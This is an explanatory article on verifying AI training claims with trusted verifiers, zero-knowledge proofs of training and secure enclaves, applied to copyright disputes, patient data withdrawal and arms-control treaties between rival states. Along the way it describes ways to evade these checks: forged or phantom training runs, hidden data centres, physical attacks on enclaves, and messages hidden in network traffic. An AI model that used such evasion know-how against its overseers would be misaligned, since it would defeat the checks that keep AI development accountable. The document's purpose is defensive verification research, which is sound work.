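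How much a clean record shows depends on how many leaks the agency would notice. Suppose an agency shows secret files to 3,000 experts and finds no leaks. If it would notice every leak, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one expert in 1,000 leaks. If it would notice only one leak in ten, it can be equally confident only that fewer than about one in 100 does. None of these agencies has published the figures needed for this calculation, and nobody has a track record with training logs.

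### Making the duty stronger

The simplest safeguard is to have the verifier work where the data is kept, as researchers do when they use census data at secure centres. This would have made it harder for Sweet to leave the PCAOB with inspection plans on his own computer. A neutral party should control the room where the verifier works, because OpenAI's opponents lost work on machines that OpenAI ran.

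The computers should also block copying, and a second person should approve anything that leaves the room. Usually only the result of the check needs to leave. A whole log is hard to steal because it is so large, but someone could copy a patient's record onto a scrap of paper, so a rule against phones and cameras can't prevent every leak.

Access records raise the chance of catching a leaker, and research on deterrence suggests that raising this chance is the most useful way to deter leaks. The records should show each search and what it returned, and someone should compare both with the task. Littlejohn's broad searches were meant to look innocent, and a system that flagged only large downloads would have missed him. Somebody outside the verifier's team should keep the records, since Littlejohn destroyed evidence. The developer shouldn't see them until the check is over.

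To help trace leaks, the verifier can assign different segments of the training text to different people. If only two of its 40 engineers could open the segment that leaked, the investigation starts with two suspects. Publishers sometimes trace leaks by giving each reader a slightly different copy, but that won't work here because replay needs the exact original text.

The verifier should set a date for deletion before it receives the log. It may have to keep the text until any appeal is over, but it can then delete the text and keep only the hashes, the tolerances and the results. Backups need the same deadline. An outside inspector can confirm that the verifier has wiped its own machines, though nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

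Everyone who handles the log should be personally liable for leaking it, and their employer should be liable too, since few individuals could pay for the harm. Insurance could guarantee payment, and a fixed minimum payment would spare victims from putting a price on their lost privacy. The verifier could also bar its staff from taking jobs with the developer or its competitors for a year or two after a check. That would address the motive behind the leaks to KPMG and Goldman Sachs, but would also deter some of the few engineers who know how to replay a large training run from joining the verifier.

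## What can cryptography do instead, and at what cost?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can prove a single statement about the log, such as that a certain book was not in the training data, without showing the log to the verifier, who therefore can't leak it. So far this works only for small models or single training steps, because proving a step of a large model takes thousands of times longer than running it. Secure enclaves are far faster, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

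### How a proof of training works

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) requires such a proof to show that the developer holds a dataset matching one commitment and a model matching another, and that the developer trained the model on that dataset with a stated algorithm. The verifier receives the two commitments, the algorithm and the proof, but not the dataset or the model.

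*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that works this way. The developer commits to every item in the dataset and posts the commitments publicly. A public source of random numbers then sets the order of the items in training, so the developer can't pick a convenient one. The developer trains the model, proves that each update was computed correctly, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

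To prove an update, the developer has to express it as equations between whole numbers. Each fraction becomes a whole number when the developer multiplies it by a fixed scale factor and rounds. Even a division then needs its own equation. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer proves that some number r satisfies

2a + c = 2c · b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

Suppose a gradient is 70 in these units and the learning rate is 0.01, so the developer must divide 70 by 100. The equation holds with b = 1 and r = 40, so the weight moves by one unit. Dropping the fraction would give 0, and the weight would not move. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest whole number improved accuracy by up to 11%. Exponentials and similar functions don't fit into simple equations, so the developer uses a public table of correct input-output pairs and proves that every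 pair in the calculation appears in it.

Running a large model involves far too many equations to check one at a time. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), running a model with 7 billion weights over 2,048 tokens takes about 10 trillion multiplications, not counting training. Most of these are part of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer answers with a short polynomial. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

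If the developer lies about the total, at least one of its polynomials must be wrong. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random number almost always exposes the difference. The chance that a lie survives m rounds is at most

m · d / |F|

Here |F| is the number of values the random number can take. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2²⁵⁴ values, which makes the chance negligible. It also replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of the developer's earlier messages, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

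Because the arithmetic is exact, the verifier doesn't need to allow for hardware noise. If a developer swapped a batch for a similar one, as in Kong and colleagues' forgeries, the weights would be slightly different and the proof would fail, unless the new batch gave exactly the same numbers.

The proof reveals some of the developer's secrets. ZkAudit discloses the model's architecture, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because anyone who checks the proof needs to know which procedure it covers. A judge or regulator could read the procedure without publishing it.

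### Proving that an item is absent

Kong and colleagues suggested that an accused developer should first prove that the disputed item is missing from a committed dataset, then prove that training ran on that dataset. The first proof takes little computation. *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) uses a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines the hashes of items in pairs until a single hash commits to the whole set. In one common version, an item's hash determines its place in the tree. To prove that a photograph is absent, the developer reveals the few hashes that lead to its place and shows that the place is empty.

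In Sun and Zhang's test on 50,000 small images, proving that ten images were absent took 147 hashes, and the verifier checked them in about a millisecond. The answers were always right, while the best membership inference test they cite reached at most 63.7% accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to membership inference, which works without the developer's help.

The second proof takes more computation, but the first is of little use without it, because a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. Sun and Zhang propose that a government agency check the proof of training once and endorse the commitments to the dataset and model. Writers and artists could then ask the developer about their own work without checking the training themselves. The agency, which Sun and Zhang call a trusted verifier, wouldn't see the dataset or the weights, so it could leak much less than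 an agency that replayed a log.

An exact-match proof would still miss a slightly altered copy. ZkAudit allows broader questions because the person asking can supply any function of the data and weights, and the developer proves its output. The function could, for example, measure how closely each training image resembles a given photograph. But the developer would have to prove a calculation over the whole dataset, which would take far more computation than revealing a few hashes.

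### From logistic regression to 13 billion weights

Garg and colleagues gave the first practical proofs of training, for logistic regression. On a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, training took about a second and generating the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory stage that they did not time. The proof was less than 350 megabytes, under a tenth of the size of the dataset. Earlier researchers who tried a general-purpose proof system on a similar model ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

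*zkDL* (2023) presented the first proofs of training for deep neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves training one update at a time, so the developer doesn't have to decide the number of updates beforehand. For an image model with 10 million weights, each update took about 15 minutes to prove.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed ZkAudit because they thought the two sides could rarely agree on a trusted third party. A court can still impose an inspection, as in the OpenAI lawsuits. The researchers also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together while hiding their inputs from one another. They estimated that training even an eight-layer network this way could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees. With ZkAudit, an audit cost as little as $10 for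 a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

Language models are much larger, and researchers have mostly worked on proofs for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps, each using one text, on models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest for which anyone seems to have proved a training step. The proof took between 122 and 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and combines the proofs for a whole run into one of about 4 megabytes that a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. Even at that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a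 better method.

In *zkLLMPoT*, a newer system by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some test texts, and the developer then proves how well the model does on them. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system doesn't prove anything about how the developer trained the model or on what data. An auditor could test a novel and find that the model predicts it suspiciously well, but this is still membership inference, and the proof guarantees only that the score is correct.

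| Work | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole training run | About 1,000 | 70 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One update on one image | 3.5 million | 48 seconds to 5.5 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | One update | 10 million | 15 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
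| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one text | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A test score, without the training | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes | Under half a second |

The times come from different machines, and those in the last three rows leave out most or all of the time needed to make commitments. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of the main operations instead of timing a complete proof.

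### How far this is from a full training run

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, reran that system and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same machine. For a model with 7 billion weights and text of 64 tokens, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it. With 2,048 tokens, proving took 11,100 times as long. Checking the 2,048-token proof took about 40 seconds, compared with the few seconds that Liao and colleagues had reported.

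At the speed Xia and colleagues measured on the longer text, one chip would need about 1,600 years to prove the training on all 400 billion tokens of the OPEN-1B run. This estimate is rough, because OPEN-1B is smaller than the model they tested but its training changes every weight. Many chips could share the work, but someone would have to pay for them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the cost of training Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, at $60 million to $120 million. If proving the training cost 5,000 times as much, the proof would cost at least $300 billion. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Some models now have around a trillion weights, although they use only a fraction of them for each token.

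Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are designed for short, approximate numbers, while proof systems need exact ones, often 256 bits long. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, storing and processing these values took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

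Special chips could help, but possibly less than their makers' figures suggest. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs and found that only three had been tested with a neural network, and none with a language model. When engineers speed up one part of a proof, another part usually becomes the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues made four changes to software for proving a language model's output, which cut the total time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

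Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could make proofs of large training runs possible within about three years. The developer would commit to the data, starting weights and architecture before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor's device would record hashes of the traffic between the computers. The auditor would later choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results matched both sets of hashes. The proof would cover the approximate arithmetic that AI chips use, so the developer wouldn't need to train with whole numbers.

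The design would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to use slower, repeatable calculations. That estimate doesn't include the proofs themselves. The design is still a proposal with 13 open problems, and it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

Much of the saving comes from proving only a sample of the training steps. The auditor would learn much less about the training data than in an ordinary replay, but could miss a single hidden book just as easily.

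The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, is more cautious. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively ranks using computers with no outside connection to examine evidence first, and zero-knowledge proofs second, "if and when they mature".

There may also be ways to avoid proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible fit to the committed data, however it was trained. This suits simple models that have a single best fit. Large neural networks generally don't have one, and two developers can train them on the same data and get very different weights.

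### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave runs a program where even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program's code and signs the hash with a secret key, a process called attestation. A verifier who has read the code can compute the same hash, check the signature, and conclude that this exact program ran on a genuine chip. The program could train the model, or it could check a log and report only the result, as in Jin and colleagues' system for checking fine-tuning.

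Enclaves on ordinary processors are common but too slow for training large models. Enclaves that also protect the GPUs are newer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the most recent platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support them. The older H100 has to encrypt data on its way in and out, which slows training considerably, and the A100 has no enclave.

Ge and colleagues designed a system for these older GPUs. Their aim is to certify differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the finished model. Formally, a training method M is differentially private if

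Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of models that the training could produce. When ε and δ are small, the training is almost as likely to produce a given model with a patient's record as without it, so the finished model reveals very little about whether the record was in the data. For many patients, this would be nearly as good as proof that the developer never used their record.

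To protect privacy, the training software limits how far any one item can move the weights, then adds random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out while still promising privacy. In Ge and colleagues' design, people give their data to the company, the company trains the model, and a government regulator checks a certificate that the company followed the method, without needing to see the data.

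The GPUs calculate the gradients, which is most of the computation, and the enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise and makes each update. Because the company could tamper with the GPUs, the enclave recalculates a random sample of their results. On language models, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. Running everything inside the enclave would have made training eight to nine times slower. By comparison, Liang and colleagues cite a cryptographic proof of differentially private training that took about 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights, with the auditor online throughout.

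The speed comes with some loss of certainty. Ge and colleagues tested attacks in which the company cheated in fewer than 50 steps, under 1% of the run, and found that the cheating barely improved the model and leaked no measurable extra information about individual records. They don't claim that every such attack would fail. Their result is reassuring about privacy but less so about copyright, because a developer needs only one step to train on an unlisted book, and the enclave might not recheck that step.

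An enclave moves much of the trust from the developer to the chip maker. The verifier has to believe that the maker designed the chip well, kept the signing keys secret, and would not sign a false report for a favoured customer or its own government. Only a few companies make suitable chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for treaties, because governments may not want to rely on another country's manufacturer.

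The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that could defeat widely used enclaves. This is a particular problem when checking developers, who often own the computers being inspected. A verifier could keep the computers in a neutral data centre, but would then have to trust the staff there.

### What a valid proof leaves open

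Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor an enclave can show that the committed data matches its label. A file labelled "licensed news archive" might contain articles the developer copied without permission, and the calculations would still be correct. Someone would therefore have to investigate where the data came from. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave.

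A proof about one training run also doesn't rule out other runs. A developer could train one model on a novel, have it write summaries and imitations, and train a second model on those. The developer could then truthfully prove that the novel was never in the second model's data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the related problem of phantom runs, in which the developer invents a consistent set of commitments for training that never happened. Their network device is meant to prevent this, but it can monitor only the computers it is connected to.

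Users also can't tell from the proof whether the model that answers their questions is the one the developer committed to. The developer would have to prove each answer too, or run the model in an enclave. Proofs of answers have sped up more than proofs of training. In 2024, proving one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took about 13 minutes. By 2026, according to Xia and colleagues, a company called Attestable had reported proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. Developers may therefore be able to prove which model they are running long before they can prove how they trained it.

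Someone also has to check the proof software. When Xia and colleagues tested their revised version of a published program for proving a language model's output, it rejected damaged inputs and incomplete weight files. But it still accepted a proof after they changed the values of the weights, because it did not ensure that the proof was made with the weights the developer was supposed to have used. A member of the public who sees only "proof valid" could not notice such a mistake, so most people would be trusting the experts who had reviewed the code.

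Finally, a proof can settle only a question that someone has written as an exact calculation. With ZkAudit, a novelist can ask a new question after training has finished, because the commitments stay fixed. But suppose the data contains an unauthorised translation of her novel. If she asks whether the novel itself is in the data, the developer can correctly prove that it isn't, and she has no reason to ask anything else. An expert searching the data for her name would probably find the translation without having thought to look for one.

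## Which approach suits which case, and can they be combined?

A trusted verifier, a zero-knowledge proof and a secure enclave fail in different ways, so the choice depends largely on which failure would do the most harm.

| | Trusted verifier reads the log | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The verifier, and whoever would punish a leak | The experts who reviewed the proof software | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine |
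| What is exposed, and to whom | Up to the whole log, to the verifier's staff | The training procedure and the answer, to anyone who checks | The program's output, to whoever receives it |
| Cost to the developer | Storing the log and supervising the visit | Thousands of times the cost of each step proved | About 4% to 36% more training time in tests on language models |
| Cost to the verifier | Chips, engineers and secure premises | Seconds to minutes of computing | Reviewing the code and checking a signature |
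| What it establishes | The log fits the checkpoints wherever the verifier replayed it | One exact statement about committed data is true | A known program ran on a genuine chip and gave this output |
| What happens if it fails | Private data leaks, or a forgery passes | A false statement passes, but the data stays secret | Private data leaks, or a false result passes |
| Can outsiders check the result? | No, they rely on the verifier's word | Yes | Yes, if they can read the program's code |

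An enclave improves most on a human verifier in the last row. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that each party can check the chip's signed report for itself. Each party also sends the chip a fresh random number that it must include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves suit small checks on a single GPU better than the largest training runs. Recomputing pieces of a run in an enclave, as Jin and colleagues do, is therefore more realistic than training a very large model there.

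### An author who claims a book was used

An author who sues a developer mainly needs to find their book in the training data. A trusted verifier can work well here because a court can satisfy all four assumptions this approach depends on. Searching text takes much less equipment than replaying training, so the court can find a capable expert. The judge can choose someone neutral, punish a leak as contempt of court, and have the data kept on a guarded computer. The main obstacle is cost, which authors can share by suing as a group.

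The expert can run a quick test for exact matches before searching by hand. Suppose the developer hashes every run of 50 consecutive words in its dataset, and the expert compares those hashes with the hashes of 2,000 separate 50-word passages from the book. If the dataset contains a scanned copy with one wrong word in every hundred, each passage has a 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 60%, chance of containing no errors, so about 1,200 passages would match. A translation would produce no matches, so a negative result wouldn't rule out that the dataset contains the book in some form.

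If the search finds nothing and the developer wants to prove that it never used the book, neither a sampled replay nor any existing zero-knowledge proof would be enough. The court would have to weigh the log alongside download records and testimony.

### A patient who wants a record taken out

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, and a patient later withdraws permission to use her record. The hospital says it has retrained the model without the record, and she wants proof.

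A data protection authority could check this. It is usually neutral, the law binds its staff to secrecy, and replaying a small model's training may take only one GPU. But it is doubtful that the authority can keep the data secure. To check on one patient, it would have to collect the medical records of all the other patients, who didn't request the check and would be harmed if a hacker got in.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk, and hospital models are often small enough for one. The hospital would prove that it had trained the new model on a committed dataset in which no record has her patient number. A proof that only showed one particular file was absent would miss a second copy of her record with a corrected address.

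The hospital can also prepare for withdrawals by splitting its records among 20 small models and averaging their predictions. When a patient withdraws, it has to retrain and prove only the model that used her record, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The combined model may be less accurate, because each part learns from fewer patients.

The hospital should give the proof only to the patient. If anyone could ask whether a named person's record was in the dataset, an employer could find out whether an employee had been treated at the hospital. The authority would still have to check that the committed dataset is really the hospital's.

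For a model too large for such a proof, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training in an enclave. Before patients send their data, they can check that the enclave's software outputs only the finished model and then deletes the data. The software deletes only the enclave's copy. The hospital usually has to keep the original records to treat the patients, and nobody can prove that it has destroyed every copy of the old model. The authority can order the hospital to stop using that model and punish it if it disobeys.

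### Why rival states are the hardest case

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a certain number of calculations. Each wants to check the other's training logs, but the logs contain some of each state's most valuable secrets.

Both states have engineers who could replay a segment, so the verifier can have the necessary skill. The other three assumptions mostly fail. Few countries have both enough AI chips to do the checking and no close ties to either side. The verifier would have to protect the data from the world's best hackers. The two states share no court that could punish a leak, and a government might promote an inspector who stole the rival's model instead of punishing them.

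The prospect of losing the agreement deters the states themselves. MIRI uses a condition much like Becker's, in which the penalty is what a state loses by getting caught. The threat works better against secret training than against spying. A state that discovers an illegal training run can respond before the model does much damage, but it can't take back a stolen model.

The states have an easier task than the author in one respect. Sampling is good at finding large violations, and a training run well over the limit takes up a large share of somebody's chips for weeks, whereas a book may appear in only one training step.

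### Shavit's design

Checking the declared logs would not reveal a training run that a state had left out. For this case, Shavit proposed in 2023 that each AI chip save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and record the copy's hash. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy is only a fragment. The state would have to produce a training log that explains every fragment the inspectors find.

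Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering. If an illegal run used c of a state's C chips for t days, and each chip saves f copies a day on average, the chance that s inspections will find evidence of the run is

1 − (1 − (c/C) · (1 − e^(−ft)))^s

The term with e is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one copy. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, and the run used 1% of the chips for 30 days, inspectors need about 240 inspections for a 90% chance of finding the run. Spreading the run over more chips for less time doesn't help the cheater, because inspectors are then more likely to pick a chip that took part.

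Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of around 10²⁵ calculations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, which would need about twice as many inspections, though larger runs are easier to find.

The log check itself keeps the contents secret from the inspectors:

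1. During training, the state keeps a complete log.
2. It gives the verifier only the hashes of the files in the log, along with the hashes from its chips. It may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
3. The verifier chooses which segments to replay and which data to examine, still without seeing any of the contents.
4. The state loads the chosen files onto the isolated trusted cluster, which has no permanent storage. The cluster hashes the files to confirm that they match what the state declared.
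5. The cluster replays each segment and compares the relevant part of the result with the fragment from the chip, within a tolerance.
6. It reports a pass or a failure, and a failure leads to an investigation. If the log passes, the cluster can add up the computing power used and test the finished model.

The state must commit to its log before it learns how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. But Shavit had no proof that a state couldn't construct a second log for the same fragments, and left that problem to later researchers.

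### Building computers that both sides trust

Shavit's trusted cluster could belong to a neutral third party, or the two states could supervise it together, but both arrangements are difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that any company in the supply chain could have hidden a weakness in the chips, and that the states might need to work together for years before both trusted the same hardware.

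*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes dividing the work so that neither state has to trust the other completely. The verifying state supplies, guards and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and checks that only the agreed information gets out. A hidden weakness in the chips is then much less useful for stealing data, because the data still has to leave the room.

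The verifying state may have to replay the training on the same type of chip that its rival used, possibly one its rival made. The report suggests also converting the code to run on the verifying state's own chips and comparing the results. They wouldn't match exactly, but a rigged chip could alter its results only slightly without being detected.

More recent designs aim to avoid jointly trusted chips. In MIRI's 2026 proposal, devices on the network cables record hashes of the data passing through a data centre. The verifying state receives only the hashes and later asks for a random sample of the data, which stays in a sealed room on site. Each state repeats the security-critical calculations on hardware it trusts, and the states compare results.

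*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for one of these devices. The device sits between the data centre and the outside world and hashes all traffic that passes between them. A simple optical splitter gives the inspected state a copy of the signal going to the verifying state, so the inspected state can confirm that the signal contains only hashes. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message, using random numbers that the two states generate together. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to send the results out of the building over the network.

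### How soon could states use this?

Some parts of the system could be ready sooner than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that data centres could start keeping suitable training logs in under a year, while partial replay in a trusted data centre would take one to five years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states can't yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They also recommend a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can check private data without revealing it.

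Some of this work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, reports that the firm is building a pilot system that recomputes work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a site for testing attacks on such systems. Both projects are far smaller than a large training run.

States that can't wait for the missing technology could accept more intrusive inspections instead. Inspectors could read the code and data, live at the site and have little contact with home for a period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this might be tolerable because AI secrets can go out of date within months or a couple of years. That argument is weaker for personal information in the training data, such as medical histories, because it stays sensitive.

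For a simple limit on training, the states might not need to open the logs. The same report describes dividing the chips into groups of about 128 and restricting the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. According to the report, this should take less than a year to set up. The method could stop working if researchers find ways to train over slow connections, and the restrictions might be too strict for images and video.

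None of these methods finds a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include replay. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden computers would be the first part of such a treaty to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. Even a perfect check of every declared log would not detect a hidden run of that size, so the states would also have to track chips from the factory.

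### Secrecy in weapons inspections

Weapons inspectors have worked between rival countries for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers how far the IAEA's methods could guide AI verification. The agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and a country can refuse particular inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave the job. The head of the inspection body can discipline staff who leak, and in serious cases can lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. But the body isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a country whose secret is leaked can't claim compensation from it.

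These treaties rely as much on limiting what inspectors see as on punishing them. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives stay with the inspectors throughout the visit. During a surprise chemical inspection, the host country can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, because the inspectors are looking for chemicals. Inspectors of a training log need the data on the computers, so the sealed room is more important for AI than for chemical weapons.

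The rules have sometimes been broken. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A rival that remembers this would want inspectors to leave with no valuable information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets inspectors examine training code and data on site but forbids them to remove data or storage devices.

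### Combining the approaches within one country

A regulator or court has powers that rival states lack over each other, but it could use much of the same technology that they would use to check each other's training. A combined check might start before training, when the developer commits to its dataset and derives the random seed from it. The developer would also commit to each checkpoint when saving it. These steps stop the developer from rewriting the log after a complaint and make it much harder to plan a forgery in advance. They don't reveal a book that the developer used but left out of the declared dataset, or a pirated archive with a false label.

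After a complaint, the replay could take place in a sealed room where, as in the treaty designs, the verifier brings the computers and the developer guards the exits. The developer then couldn't erase the verifier's work, as OpenAI's engineers accidentally did in the copyright lawsuits, and the verifier couldn't carry the dataset away. Computers with no outside connection are also much harder to hack. But a large model may need hundreds of chips, which few regulators could bring to a developer's office.

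An enclave would let the regulator use the developer's own chips instead. The regulator would approve a program that replays the chosen segments and reports only whether they match. This would save money and hide the text even from the regulator's engineers. But the developer would again have physical access to the chips and could try to break into the enclave, though an inspector in the room would make that harder.

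People would still have to search the data for altered copies, translations and other unexpected content. With names masked and access recorded, the legal duty of secrecy would cover a few hundred passages instead of billions of words. An inspector could still remember a patient's diagnosis, and the law couldn't stop someone who was willing to go to prison for a leak.

Cryptography could reduce the work of handling later complaints. Once the regulator had checked the log, it could endorse the developer's cryptographic commitment to the dataset, much as Sun and Zhang propose for a proof of training. Authors could then ask for proof that their exact text was absent without another inspection, so one replay, which takes a lot of computation, could serve thousands of people. The endorsement would have to state how much of the run the regulator had replayed.

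Combining the methods creates more parts to maintain, and a mistake in any of them can look like cheating. MIRI warns that a cheater can always blame the equipment if every mismatch might be a technical fault, and that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The two sides should decide beforehand what happens after a mismatch, such as a second replay on different computers and then access to more of the log.

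### Is it worth waiting for cryptography?

People who prefer a trusted verifier argue that disputes are already happening, and that a court deciding a copyright case can't wait for a proof that might cost more to produce than the model did. Shavit set zero-knowledge proofs aside in 2023 because they couldn't handle long training runs for models with billions of weights. Even a fast proof would cover only the claims someone had thought to check.

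The opposing argument is that a trusted verifier only shifts the problem of trust, because people who doubt a developer must then trust an inspector, the inspector's employer and whoever would punish a leak. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could instead verify a treaty by running computations on private data, without revealing their secrets. An institution can also change its practices after it receives the data, as the Census Bureau did in wartime. If the verifier receives only a proof that reveals none of the data, it has no private data to disclose later.

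This objection is strongest between rival states, which would have to create the institution from scratch and where no one would punish a leak. It is much weaker in a copyright lawsuit, because the court already has power over both sides whether they trust it or not. Cryptography doesn't remove the need for institutions, since someone still has to act on the result.

A developer can also use different approaches at different times. If it commits to its log during training, a verifier can replay a sample now, and the developer may be able to prove the rest cryptographically later. Anyone who forged the log would risk failing tests that nobody has invented yet. But the developer must keep the data until the methods improve, and a hospital or publisher might reasonably want it deleted.
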